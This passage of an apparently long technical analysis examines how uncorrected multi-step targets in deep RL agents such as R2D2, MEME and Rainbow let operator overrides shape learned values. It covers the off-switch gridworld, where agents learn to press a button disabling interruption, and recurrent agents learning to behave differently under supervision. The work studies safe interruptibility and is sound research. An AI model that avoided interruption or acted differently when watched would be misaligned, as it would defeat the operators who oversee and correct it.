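With the higher discount factor, more bias can build up through bootstrapping. Ignoring the compression, the final error under Ghanem and Ghogho's bound is at most about 67 times the largest bias in a single window, compared with about 34 times for three-step targets with a discount factor of 0.99.

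The age of the data also causes mismatches. Kapturowski and colleagues measured the parameter lag, the number of updates between the network that chose the logged actions and the network that trains on them. It was about 1,500 updates with 256 actors and about 5,500 with 64, because fewer actors take longer to replace the memory's contents. R2D2's learner makes about five updates a second, according to *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020), which describes a successor with the same training setup. The lags are therefore about five and 18 minutes.

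We estimate that Ape-X's average lag is also about 1,500 updates, half the age of its oldest data. But each R2D2 update uses 64 sequences of 80 steps, or 5,120 steps, ten times as many as an Ape-X update, so the same number of updates may change R2D2's network more.

Schaul and colleagues measured rates of policy churn in a variant of R2D2. At those rates, and under the same independence assumption as for Ape-X, between 59% and 97% of five-step windows would contain an interior action that the current greedy policy would not take. Many of these mismatches probably reduce reward only slightly.

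### R2D2 stores what a correction needs

A recurrent network can't learn from isolated transitions, because its output depends on what came before. R2D2's actors therefore send sequences of 80 consecutive steps to the replay memory, each overlapping the next by 40 steps. Each sequence contains the state, action and reward at every step, and the network's recurrent state at the start.

This is most of the information that Ape-X's actors discard. The learner also runs its network over the whole sequence, so it already has the Q-values at each interior state. It could use these values and the logged actions to end a window at the first action that isn't greedy.

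Kapturowski and colleagues could easily have corrected R2D2's targets but chose not to. They describe IMPALA's correction but don't explain why R2D2 has none. Rowland and colleagues later ran R2D2 with a correction called C-trace, which confirms that the agent can use one.

R2D2 stores whole sequences and gives each one a single replay priority, a mixture of the largest and the average error in it. One surprising interruption can therefore raise the priority of all 80 steps in a sequence, including those that have nothing to do with the operator.

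### Signs of a coming interruption

Nobody appears to have trained R2D2 with an operator who overrides it, so we can only infer how its memory affects the leak. If an event early in an episode tends to precede an override, the recurrent state can retain it, and the network can use it to predict its targets. The network can then lower its value estimates after that event, rather than whenever the agent is in the place where overrides happen.

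Suppose an operator is present in half of the corridor episodes and, when present, imposes a retreat on 90% of the visits to c. The agent sees the operator at the start of the episode but not at the fork. A network without memory can't distinguish the two kinds of episode at the fork. Leaving the compression aside, its value for "short" settles at 5.5, and it always takes the detour. A recurrent network can learn a value of 1 when the operator is present and 10 when the operator is absent, so it would take the detour only in episodes with the operator.

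If the interruptions ended but the operator still came to half of the episodes, the recurrent agent would earn an average of 9 per episode and the memoryless agent 8. But the recurrent agent has also learned to behave differently under supervision, which may matter more to the people who supervise it. With one-step targets, both networks would learn a value of 10 for "short" in every episode.

A network without memory could also do this if the sign were still on the screen at the fork. Memory extends the effect to signs that have disappeared, including an earlier interruption in the same episode. The successor described in *Never Give Up* also feeds the previous action and reward into the network, which could make an unusual action easier to detect.

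The length of the training sequences probably limits how far back such a sign can be. Each sequence covers eighty steps, a little over five seconds of play, and the learner can't directly adjust the network to remember anything from before the sequence began. The stored recurrent state may still contain older information, but only if something else causes the network to keep it.

### Retrace in Never Give Up and Agent57

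In *Never Give Up*, Badia and colleagues give R2D2 an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and train up to 32 policies that weight this bonus differently. They also replace the five-step target with Retrace, the correction that Tang and colleagues adapted to distributions of returns, but they don't explain why.

Retrace starts from the current Q-value and adds a series of adjustments:

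$$\hat{y}_t = Q(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, (c_{t+1} \cdots c_{t+k})\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

Each adjustment compares the value of a logged action with what followed it,

$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a|s_{i+1})\, Q(s_{i+1},a) - Q(s_i,a_i),$$

and the coefficients $c_i = \lambda \min(1, \rho_i)$ are capped importance ratios, with $\lambda = 0.95$. The agent applies the compression $h$ to this target as well.

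In the corridor, suppose the network already has the right values at c and some wrong value $q$ for "short". The first adjustment is $10 - q$, which brings the target to 10. If the agent then goes forward, the second adjustment is $10 - 10 = 0$. If the operator imposes a retreat, it is $0 - 0 = 0$, because Retrace subtracts the value of retreating, not the value of the best action. The target is 10 in both cases. (The target policy in *Never Give Up* keeps an exploration rate of 1%, which lowers this to about 9.95.)

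The coefficient for the imposed action had no effect in this example because it multiplied zero. Coefficients matter while the values are still wrong. They limit how much the rest of a mismatched sequence influences the target, and Retrace's convergence guarantee depends on them.

Retrace lowered R2D2's scores. *Never Give Up* reports a median of 1451.8% for R2D2 with Retrace, compared with the original 1920.6%. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, give a fuller comparison and state that the two versions are otherwise the same algorithm:

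| | R2D2 with five-step targets | R2D2 with Retrace |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 1,936% | 1,458% |
| Mean score | 4,622% | 3,518% |
| Score at the 20th percentile of games | 215% | 267% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| Games above the human level | 52 | 52 |

The uncorrected version did better mainly in games where both versions were already far above human level, and its advantage varied from game to game. In Beam Rider, the five-step agent in *Never Give Up* scored 188,200 and the Retrace agent 111,100, while in Pong, Breakout and Q*bert the two scored nearly the same.

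This comparison doesn't show that the bias itself is useful, because Retrace also changed the length of the targets. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no mismatches, the weights on successive steps add up to about 20 steps. If 20% of the logged actions disagree with the greedy policy and each disagreement cuts the trace completely, the sum falls to about four, and at 60% it falls to 1.6. Frequent policy churn could therefore make Retrace's targets shorter than R2D2's fixed five steps, so rewards would take longer to reach earlier states.

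Agent57 keeps Retrace and learns separate values for the game's rewards and the novelty bonus, with one target policy for both. It also adds a controller that chooses which of its policies should collect data. It was the first agent to beat the human level in all 57 games, though it needed 78 billion frames. *Agent57* also reports adding a similar controller to R2D2 with Retrace so that the agent could adjust its discount factor during training, which raised the median to 2,358%. A corrected agent can thus outscore the original R2D2, but that gain comes from the controller.

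### MEME and the tolerance for small departures

MEME, a later agent built on Agent57, reached the human level in all 57 games after 390 million frames. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) explain that they replaced Retrace because it cut traces too aggressively with ε-greedy policies, which slowed learning.

MEME's developers first tried Peng's Q(λ), which has no correction. It needed less data in many games with frequent rewards, but its performance tended to fall as the data became more off-policy. This happened when the learner reused each sequence more often or trained one policy on data from another. MEME replays each piece of experience about six times and trains all 16 of its policies on every sequence, so an uncorrected target suited it badly.

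The alternatives they considered fit one formula. With $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$, it can be written as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, (\lambda_{t+1} \cdots \lambda_{t+k}) \big[r_{t+k} + \gamma V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k})\big].$$

Once the values are right, each bracket equals the advantage of the logged action on average. The coefficients decide which of these advantages enter the target:

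- Peng's Q(λ) uses the same coefficient for every action, so every costly interior action lowers the target.
- Watkins's Q(λ) sets the coefficient to zero at the first action that isn't greedy, so only actions with an advantage of zero get through.
- Soft Watkins Q(λ), the version in MEME, also lets through actions whose value is within about 1% of the best one.

The soft version replaces the maximum with an average over a target policy that keeps some randomness, but the principle is the same. An imposed retreat at c has a value of 0, far below the 10 for going forward, so MEME would cut the trace there and value "short" at close to 10. An override that loses less than 1% of the value would not cut the trace. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a long run of overrides that each lose just under 1% could lower a target by nearly a fifth in the worst case.

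MEME also reduces unnecessary cuts by using a target policy that changes more smoothly than the greedy policy. It trains a separate policy output to imitate the greedy policy over many updates, and uses a version of that output as the target policy. A logged action then doesn't count as a mismatch just because the latest update reversed the ranking of two actions with nearly equal values.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* confirms that the new target cuts less. On eight test games, the average coefficient was lowest for Retrace, higher for Watkins's method and higher still for the soft version. The soft version improved learning speed most in games with rare rewards and long delays between actions and their results. MEME's 200-fold reduction in data over Agent57 does not measure the target's benefit, because the largest drop in the ablations came from removing a different part, which lets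 the agent bootstrap from its current network without becoming unstable.

MEME's researchers also tested it with sticky actions, a mild form of override where the game ignores the agent's choice on some steps and repeats its previous action. The agent still passed the human level in every game, but it took 505 million frames instead of 390 million, and its mean score after a billion frames fell from 4,087% to 3,463%. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the log recording the action the agent chose instead of the one the game executed, which misled the part of the network that learns to recognise what the agent controls.

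Trace cutting depends on the same action labels. If the log records "forward" when the operator imposed "retreat", the action looks greedy and the trace continues, so the correction fails, as does the one-step guarantee. With sticky actions, the resulting lower values are correct because the game still overrides some of the agent's choices after training. An operator may later leave, and the values would then be too low.

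## Experiments that compared corrected and uncorrected returns

R2D2 stores nearly everything a correction needs but leaves the correction out, a choice that had experimental support. In most direct comparisons, agents with uncorrected returns learn faster than agents with corrected ones, and on Atari they often reach higher final scores. The comparisons also show which conditions this advantage depends on, and some of those conditions may not hold when an operator overrides the agent.

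### A small task with a hundred runs

Atari experiments take so much computation that researchers usually repeat them only a few times. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton instead used mountain car, a small task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the score is the number of steps. They trained DQN-style agents for 500 episodes and ran every version 100 times.

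Their direct test of corrections used one-step Sarsa and two related algorithms that partly average over the next action instead of using the logged one. The agents learned the values of their own ε-greedy policies, so the importance ratios only had to correct for data from older copies of the network. Over all of training, Sarsa needed an average of 829 steps per episode with the correction and 309 without it. The other two needed 580 and 485 with it, and 305 and 295 without it. The corrected agents did better only in the first 50 episodes.

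Large ratios probably caused much of the damage. With three actions and an exploration rate of 10%, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 93.3% and each other action with probability 3.3%. If an action was not greedy when the agent stored it but is greedy now, its ratio is 28, and the target multiplies a value estimate by 28. The test did not cap the ratios. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton conclude only that a naive correction can hurt.

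They then compared uncorrected n-step Q-learning with Retrace, which does cap the ratios. The table gives the average number of steps per episode, so lower is better.

| $n$ | Q-learning, all episodes | Retrace, all episodes | Q-learning, last 50 | Retrace, last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351 | 315 | 441 | 213 |
| 3 | 241 | 259 | 132 | 134 |
| 5 | 199 | 248 | 126 | 131 |
| 10 | 161 | 240 | 125 | 132 |
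| 20 | 154 | 236 | 128 | 137 |

Uncorrected 20-step Q-learning gained most of its lead over 20-step Retrace early in training. In the first 50 episodes, Q-learning averaged 305 steps and Retrace averaged 836, but by the end they were nine steps apart.

Some of that lead comes from the older copy of the network used to compute the targets, not from the policy mismatch. Retrace's target uses this copy's value estimates at every step of the window, and the agent refreshed the copy every 1,000 steps. When Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton refreshed it every 500 steps, the overall gap between the 20-step agents fell from 82 steps to 41. Q-learning hardly changed, because its target uses the copy only at the end of the window.

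### Larger replay memories

*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) found that a larger replay memory helped a simplified Rainbow with uncorrected three-step targets but made almost no difference to DQN, which uses one-step targets. When the memory grew from one million transitions to ten million, the median change over 14 Atari games was +28.7% for Rainbow and +0.1% for DQN. This is surprising because a larger memory holds more varied experience, which might be expected to help one-step targets, but also older experience, which might be expected to hurt uncorrected ones.

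To find out why Rainbow improved with a larger replay memory and DQN did not, they added Rainbow's components to DQN one at a time, and then removed them from Rainbow one at a time, on 20 games. DQN improved with the larger memory only when it was given n-step targets, and removing those targets was the only change that stopped Rainbow from improving. Prioritised replay made little difference.

In an extreme case, new agents learned only from the stored experience of an earlier DQN agent and never played the games. Windows longer than one step still improved the scores, and $n=3$ did well. This is strong evidence that uncorrected targets work with old data, but the data came from an agent that was learning to win the same games, so many of its actions were probably reasonable.

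Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations for the link between n-step targets and memory size:

- **A smaller share for the bootstrap.** An n-step target multiplies the agent's own estimate by $\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma$, which might keep learning stable on old data. They gave one-step DQN the same factor, with the target $r_t + \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)$. It gained nothing from a larger memory, which counts against this explanation.
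- **Noise.** Longer targets are noisier, and a larger memory might smooth this out. If so, the gain should shrink in less random games. Turning off sticky actions did reduce the gain, and by more for larger $n$, but a gain remained. Noise is therefore only part of the answer.

In another experiment, the age of the data seemed to matter a great deal. With the memory fixed at one million transitions, Rainbow's score rose by 16.9% when the oldest data was 25,000 updates old instead of 250,000, and fell by 56.8% when it was 2.5 million updates old. We can't attribute this to interior actions alone, because all the agents made the same number of updates, so the agent with the oldest data had played a tenth as many frames as the standard one.

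If an operator stops interrupting an agent, a memory ten times larger keeps the old overrides in the targets ten times as long. At 15 actions per second, a million transitions cover about 18.5 hours of play and ten million cover 7.7 days. These experiments could not show this drawback.

### Variance, contraction and bias

Rowland and colleagues explain the success of uncorrected returns as a good compromise between three quantities:

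- **Variance** measures how widely single targets scatter around their average.
- The **contraction rate**, $\Gamma$, is the factor by which a round of average updates shrinks the largest error relative to the fixed point. A smaller rate means faster learning.
- **Fixed-point bias** is the distance between the fixed point and the true values of the target policy.

They prove that the three together limit the error. If $Q$ is the current estimate, $\tilde Q$ the fixed point and $Q^\pi$ the true value function, then after one update

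$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{variance}} \;+\; \Gamma\,\|Q-\tilde Q\| \;+\; \|\tilde Q - Q^\pi\|.$$

At the start of training, $Q$ is far from the fixed point and the middle term dominates. With $\gamma=0.99$, one-step updates need about 458 rounds to reduce the distance from the fixed point to 1% of its original size, and five-step updates need 92. Later the middle term is small, but the bias remains however long training continues.

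Rowland and colleagues tested this on a chain of 20 states, where the agent had to estimate the optimal policy's value from purely random behaviour. Uncorrected targets with large $n$ were among the most accurate when there was little data, but less biased methods overtook them as the data grew. The same happened when the agents also had to improve their policies. Uncorrected returns will therefore look better in an experiment that stops early.

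#### Why no update can keep all three low

One of their theorems shows that this compromise is unavoidable when the data rarely covers what the target policy would do. The proof uses two tasks that differ only in the rewards in a region the data seldom reaches, which are as high as possible in one task and as low as possible in the other.

If the operator in the corridor imposes "retreat" on every visit to c, the log never contains "forward" and looks the same whether going forward is worth 10 or −10. Any update rule must therefore give "short" the same value in both cases, and that value is off by at least 10 in one of them.

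That error must appear in at least one of the three terms. With two-step targets it appears as bias, because the learned value settles at 0. One-step Q-learning has the right fixed point but never gets closer to it, because its target for "short" depends on the agent's initial estimate of "forward". The theorem rules out an update that does well on every such task, but it does not show that uncorrected targets are the best compromise.

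#### How fast the noise of importance weights grows

Importance-weighted targets have no bias and shrink errors as quickly as uncorrected ones, so all their cost is in the variance. Suppose the behaviour policy agrees with the greedy policy with probability $q$ at each step, independently. The ratio is then $1/q$ with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, and the average of its square is $q \times 1/q^2 = 1/q$. An n-step target multiplies $n-1$ of these ratios together, so the variance of the full weight is

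$$\frac{1}{q^{\,n-1}} - 1.$$

| Agreement per step ($q$) | $n=3$ | $n=5$ | $n=10$ | $n=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 24 | 876 |
| 50% | 3 | 15 | 511 | 524,287 |

At 70% agreement, bringing the standard error of the average weight down to 0.1 takes about 320 five-step windows or 88,000 twenty-step windows.

Uncorrected returns get noisier much more slowly as $n$ grows. In *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, Daley, White and Machado (2024) model the variance of an ordinary n-step return as the combined variance of one-step errors. Without discounting, it grows in proportion to $n$ if the errors are uncorrelated and to $n^2$ if they are perfectly correlated. A 20-step return therefore has between 20 and 400 times the variance of a one-step return. Daley and colleagues describe ignoring the off-policy bias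 as common practice in deep reinforcement learning, and they ignore it in their own experiments.

This noise is a good reason to avoid full importance weights, but not to leave out every correction. Retrace keeps the variance low without adding bias, though it is somewhat slower.

### C-trace

Rowland and colleagues designed C-trace to recover some of this speed. It applies Retrace to a blend of the target policy and the behaviour policy, $\alpha\pi + (1-\alpha)\mu$. The coefficient for each logged action becomes

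$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha\min(1,\rho).$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary Retrace. With $\alpha=0.5$, an action that the greedy policy never takes gets a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0, so the target still includes what follows, at half weight. After each batch, C-trace adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the contraction rate near a chosen level.

Rowland and colleagues tested C-trace on all 57 Atari games, aiming to match the contraction rate of a ten-step target. In R2D2, C-trace did at least as well as both uncorrected returns and Retrace, averaged over two runs per game. In DQN, with three runs per game, it learned about as quickly as uncorrected n-step targets and reached better final scores. Retrace's performance was also closer to that of uncorrected returns in DQN than in R2D2. Rowland and colleagues suggest that DQN's data is more off-policy, which would make a correction more valuable there.

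These results weaken the case for using no correction, since an agent can keep most of the speed with less bias. But C-trace chooses $\alpha$ for speed, not accuracy. In the corridor, if $\mu$ includes the operator's overrides, "short" has a value of $10\,(1-(1-\alpha)p)$ at the fixed point. With half of the visits interrupted, the agent takes the short route only if $\alpha$ is above 0.6. More overrides cut more traces, so C-trace lowers $\alpha$, which gives the overrides more influence on the values.

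The Atari agents happen to avoid this because they use the actor's own ε-greedy policy as $\mu$. With that choice, an operator's overrides would not enter the blend or the fixed point, provided the log recorded the executed actions. But the proof that C-trace converges would no longer apply, because it assumes that $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data.

### When the behaviour policy follows the learned one

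*Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (Kozuno, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives the main theoretical defence of uncorrected learning. The paper finds that, as in the corridor, Peng's Q(λ) converges to biased values if the behaviour policy stays fixed. But most agents act on what they learn, so their behaviour policy changes as they learn.

Their theorem assumes that after each round of updates, the behaviour policy moves part of the way towards the current greedy policy $\pi_k$:

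$$\mu_k = \eta\,\pi_k + (1-\eta)\,\mu_{k-1}, \qquad 1-\lambda \le \eta \le 1.$$

Under this rule, the greedy policy converges to an optimal one. The behaviour policy is a mixture of past greedy policies weighted towards recent ones, much like the data in a replay memory. With $\lambda=2/3$, $\eta$ must be at least 1/3, so after ten rounds the original behaviour makes up at most 1.7% of the mixture. As the greedy policy converges, the behaviour policy approaches it, the advantages of the interior actions approach zero, and the bias disappears.

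The theorem applies to Peng's Q(λ) and assumes that every round updates all states and actions, so it does not cover Rainbow, Ape-X or R2D2. Kozuno and colleagues list the convergence of uncorrected n-step returns as unknown.

#### Can a standing override meet this condition?

If an operator keeps overriding the agent, the behaviour policy cannot approach the greedy one unless the imposed actions are optimal. When, for example, the operator imposes "retreat" on half of the visits to c, half of the logged actions there are retreats no matter what the agent learns. With $\lambda=2/3$, Peng's method still gives "short" a value of about 6.7, and the agent takes the detour.

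Safe interruptibility even requires the opposite. As overrides become certain, the behaviour policy moves away from the greedy one wherever the two disagree.

The outlook is more encouraging when the operator leaves, because the theorem holds for any starting behaviour, including one full of overrides. With $\eta=1/3$, the share of retreats at c falls from 50% to 33% after one round and 22% after two. The value of "short" rises from 6.7 to 7.8 and then 8.5, so the agent returns to the short route after two rounds. But these rounds update every state, including c, whereas an agent that learns from its own experience rarely visits c once it prefers the detour.

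#### What uncorrected learning gains in return

Kozuno and colleagues also show why someone might accept the bias. Neural networks make errors in every update, and these errors build up. With a fixed behaviour policy, the accumulated loss grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 10,000 for one-step learning ($\lambda=0$), 3,400 for $\lambda=2/3$ and 100 for $\lambda=1$. But at $\lambda=1$ the agent learns the value of the behaviour policy.

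They showed both sides of this in a maze shaped like a binary tree. The leftmost end gives a reward of 1, the rightmost gives 0.5 and the others give none, and a fixed behaviour policy goes right 70% of the time. In shallow trees, Retrace and one-step learning found the best end, while Peng's method with $\lambda=1$ did much worse as the depth grew. In deep trees, only Peng's method with $\lambda=1$ learned anything, and it found the second-best end. At a depth of ten, the behaviour policy reaches the best end in only about six of every million episodes.

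On simulated robots, where the behaviour policy did follow the learned one, Peng's method was consistently among the best two methods, and it did better than all the others on versions with rare rewards. Retrace and C-trace generally did much worse. Kozuno and colleagues note that Retrace cuts traces immediately if the target policy picks one exact action from a continuous range, because a logged action almost never matches it.

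### When single actions barely matter

The advantage formula implies that mismatched actions add little bias when they reduce the expected return only slightly. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) reaches the same conclusion by splitting a return into the starting state's average value, the effects of the agent's actions ("skill") and the effects of chance events ("luck"). The effect of an action is its advantage under the target policy. An uncorrected target treats both kinds of effect as zero.

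Treating the effect of the agent's actions on the return (skill) as zero adds bias, while treating the effect of chance in the environment (luck) as zero only adds noise. Pan and Schölkopf suggest that uncorrected targets work in Atari partly because single actions barely change the return. Uncorrected targets probably work in mountain car for the same reason, since one wrong push out of 130 makes little difference.

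The experiments compared uncorrected returns with Direct Advantage Estimation (DAE), which learns the advantage of each logged action and subtracts it from the return. They used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games in which objects move on a coarse grid and each action matters more. In a corridor episode with an imposed retreat, for instance, DAE would subtract −10 from a return of 0 and get 10. The table shows average scores over 20 runs for different window lengths.

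| Game | Uncorrected, 8 steps | Uncorrected, 16 steps | Uncorrected, 32 steps | DAE, 8 steps | DAE, 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 5,562 | 1,180 | 308 | 15,116 | 12,560 |
| Breakout | 5,800 | 5,220 | 3,179 | 9,573 | 8,120 |
| Seaquest | 13.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 414 | 822 |
| Asterix | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 156 | 215 |
| Freeway | 5.5 | 16.8 | 8.2 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Without the correction, longer windows lowered the score in every game but Freeway. Since DAE differs from the uncorrected method only in subtracting the advantages, the ignored actions are the likely cause. The shortest window was eight steps, though, so the experiment doesn't show that Rainbow's three-step targets would fail in these games.

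Good Atari scores are therefore weak evidence about the effects of interruptions. People step in when they expect the agent's next actions to have large consequences, and an override is useful only if it changes what happens.

Suppose that 60% of the four interior actions in five-step windows differ from the greedy ones, and that each of these lowers the return by 0.1% of the state's value. The bias is then 4 × 0.6 × 0.1%, or about 0.24%. If an operator overrides one action in 5% of the windows, and each override lowers the return by half the state's value, the bias is 2.5%, about ten times as large. Counting mismatched actions would therefore greatly understate the operator's effect.

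Overrides also tend to cluster in a few places, such as the edge of a cliff, so they mostly bias the learned values of the decisions that lead there. The agent could learn to avoid that part of the environment and still get a good overall score.

### Fixed datasets and long tasks

The latest evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. According to *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026), n-step returns have recently regained attention there as a way to handle long tasks.

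*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues for uncorrected n-step returns. It compares one-step and n-step DQN on a long task and finds large errors in the one-step agent's Q-values, which it attributes to small errors accumulating from one bootstrap to the next. Changing the training settings did not solve the problem. A much larger network with a very low learning rate might, according to the paper, but n-step returns were far more effective.

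*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that methods which shorten the effective length of a task can make it impossible to identify the optimal policy. In the corridor, for example, no amount of extra data from the same operator would make the two-step agent prefer the short route.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, put the benefit and the cost into one approximate formula. For a task of $H$ steps, the squared error of the value at the start is about

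$$\frac{H}{n}\,L \;+\; \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2,$$

where $L$ is the average squared error of a single update and $\bar A$ is the average advantage of the logged actions inside the windows. The first term comes from accumulated errors and shrinks as the window grows. The second comes from the bias and grows with the window. The derivation assumes a deterministic chain of states and update errors that are random and only weakly related.

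We can use the formula to estimate how an operator's overrides affect the error. Take a task of 100 steps with $L=1$, and suppose the logged actions lose 0.05 on average. The typical error is 10 with one-step targets and 6 with five-step targets, so five-step targets are better. Now suppose an operator also overrides 2% of the steps, and each override loses 7.5. The average loss rises to 0.2, which raises the five-step error to 16.6 and leaves the one-step error at 10.

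Xu and colleagues tested for the two failures on a combination lock, a chain of states in which the right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. One-step learning became less accurate as the chain grew longer, and n-step learning failed on corrupted data. Their method continues a target through a logged action only if that action's estimated value is at least as high as those of the alternatives the agent samples. It had the lowest error at every chain length and beat both fixed-length methods on long simulated tasks. Most of its targets covered only one or a few steps, so the improvement came from choosing which targets to extend.

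The evidence for and against long uncorrected windows is therefore less contradictory than it looks. They help when the logged actions are nearly as good as the learned policy's, as was probably the case when Fedus and colleagues used data from a DQN agent. They hurt when the data mixes good and bad behaviour, as Ghanem and Ghogho expect, which probably explains the poor results in Abraham and colleagues' long maze.

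Of the settings tested, a fixed dataset is also the closest to a standing override, because the behaviour policy cannot change to match the learned policy. Ghanem and Ghogho include human operators among the usual sources of logged data, but none of these studies separated an operator's overrides from other poor actions.

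## Rainbow in gridworlds with an off switch

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained a version of Rainbow while something overrode its actions. They built a set of small rooms, each at most ten cells by ten, to test whether learning agents behave safely. They also trained A2C, an on-policy agent that learns a policy together with a value for each state. The rooms include the original versions of the off-switch and whisky gridworlds that Langlois and Everitt later used.

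Leike and colleagues set $n=1$ in every environment, which turned off Rainbow's multi-step targets. Their results with interruptions are therefore about one-step learning, but their reason for choosing $n=1$ is direct evidence about three-step targets.

### The off-switch room

The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The way to the goal leads through a narrow corridor containing an interruption cell. In half of the episodes, an agent that enters this cell stays there until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption for the rest of the episode.

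| Route | Steps | Reward without interruption | Reward with interruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 | 42 | −100 | −29 |
| By way of the button | 12 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

An agent that maximises reward presses the button. The designers want it to leave the button alone, so they score it on a hidden performance measure. This measure counts only uninterrupted episodes, where it equals the reward, so the direct route scores 42 and the button route 38. Leike and colleagues call the measure an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility, partly because it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

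"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button but Rainbow did not, which is what the theory of one-step Q-learning predicts for Rainbow.

The difference probably arises because A2C learns one value for the cell from everything that happens there, while Rainbow learns a separate value for each action. An interrupted episode keeps the agent in the cell for 96 steps and an uninterrupted one takes it through in a single step, so A2C's value for the cell is very low. Rainbow's value for moving left out of the cell is for a move that always works when the agent gets to make it.

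### How the freeze works

The paper describes the freeze as forcing the agent to stay in the cell. One-step Q-learning would treat such a freeze as part of the environment and learn to avoid it. Leike and colleagues note that the guarantee relies instead on overriding the agent's action.

The experiment used code from DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds* that replaces whatever action the agent chose with "up", and a wall above the cell keeps the agent where it is. A comment in the code describes this as a hack. Rainbow also needed a small change so that it learned from the executed "up" rather than the "left" it had proposed.

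If the log had contained the proposed action, only one in 97 records of "left" in the cell would have shown the agent moving on. Ignoring discounting, one-step Q-learning would then have valued the cell at about −50 instead of 46, and Rainbow would have pressed the button.

The code determines at the start of each episode whether to interrupt, and the board does not show the result. Langlois and Everitt removed this hidden dependence in their version of the room by adding a cell below the interruption cell. The first interruption moves the agent into the new cell, where every later action is overridden. They also found that agents learned extremely slowly how much reward they lose from a permanent interruption when step sizes shrank with the number of visits, so they used a fixed step size in this room.

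### Why three-step targets might have passed the same test

Even with its usual three-step targets, Rainbow might not have pressed the button. The agent chooses its route one step after the start, where it can turn left towards the interruption cell, three moves away, or continue down towards the button. Without discounting, the best return from there is 43 by the direct route and 39 by way of the button.

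In an exact table, moving left out of the cell keeps its correct value for every window length, because the log contains that action only in uninterrupted episodes. A window that ends while the agent is frozen therefore bootstraps from 46, as if the agent could leave on the next step. Each imposed "up" inside the window subtracts only one point.

| Window length ($n$) | Learned value of turning left | Better choice |
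|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | Direct route |
| 3 | 43 | Direct route |
| 5 | 42 | Direct route |
| 11 | 39 | Tie |
| 12 | 38.5 | Button |
| Whole episode | −28 | Button |

The three-step window happens to end just as the agent arrives in the cell. A window starting one cell further on would include one imposed action in half of the episodes, but that would lower the value only from 44 to 43.5. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, the choice still flips at twelve steps.

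A short n-step window therefore captures almost none of the loss from a 96-step freeze, even though the freeze ruins the episode. In the corridor example worked by hand, the imposed retreat ended the episode, so the whole loss fell inside the window. Testing whether interruptions leak into the learned values requires an override like that retreat, which causes an immediate and irreversible loss.

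### The whisky room

In the second room, a flask of whisky stands between the agent and a gold coin worth 50 points. Walking straight through takes four steps and earns 5 extra points for drinking the whisky, while walking around takes six steps. After drinking, the agent's exploration rate rises to 0.9 for the rest of the episode. The agent can see that it has drunk, so it can learn separate values for the states that follow.

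This room is a better test of multi-step targets because the whisky changes the behaviour policy but not what each action does. The random moves are ordinary moves, logged as executed, so one-step targets give an estimated value of 51 for going straight through and 44 for the detour.

In this environment, Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow with the Q-learning update and with the Sarsa update, and only the Sarsa version learned to walk around the whisky. They left out A2C because it does not explore with ε-greedy actions, so the whisky would have had no ε to change.

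"AI Safety Gridworlds" uses $n=1$ for Rainbow to avoid "partial on-policy behavior", and mentions that with $n=3$ the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. The paper calls Rainbow off-policy only when it does not use n-step returns.

The remark is a single sentence and gives no learning curve or number of runs. It is still valuable because it describes, in a neural-network agent, the effect that the fixed-point calculation predicts. Lengthening the window changed Rainbow's preferences through actions that the greedy policy would not have taken.

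#### How large an effect the theory predicts

If the agent bootstraps from true values, the bias from one window is too small to explain the change. After the drink, a three-step window has two interior actions, each random 90% of the time. Together they lower the target by about 2.2 points on average, which is less than the 7-point lead that drinking has.

Bootstrapping adds the rest, because at the fixed point the value of drinking is that of an agent that acts greedily on every third step and mostly at random on the other two. Its walk from the whisky to the gold works out to about ten steps on average, compared with three for a sober agent. Drinking is then worth 5 + 50 − 11 = 44, the same as the detour.

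A three-step agent with an exact value table would therefore be almost indifferent between the drink and the detour. Discounting favours the detour by another point or two because the gold comes sooner, but the agent's 20% exploration rate before it drinks takes about a point off the detour. Rainbow quickly avoids the drink, which is a stronger response than this near-tie suggests. This may be because, early in training, the agent's experience after the drink consists mostly of long random walks and its estimates have yet to recover, but the paper gives too little detail to check.

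In this room the leak helps, since the whisky's effect lasts as long as the episode, whereas an operator may leave after training.

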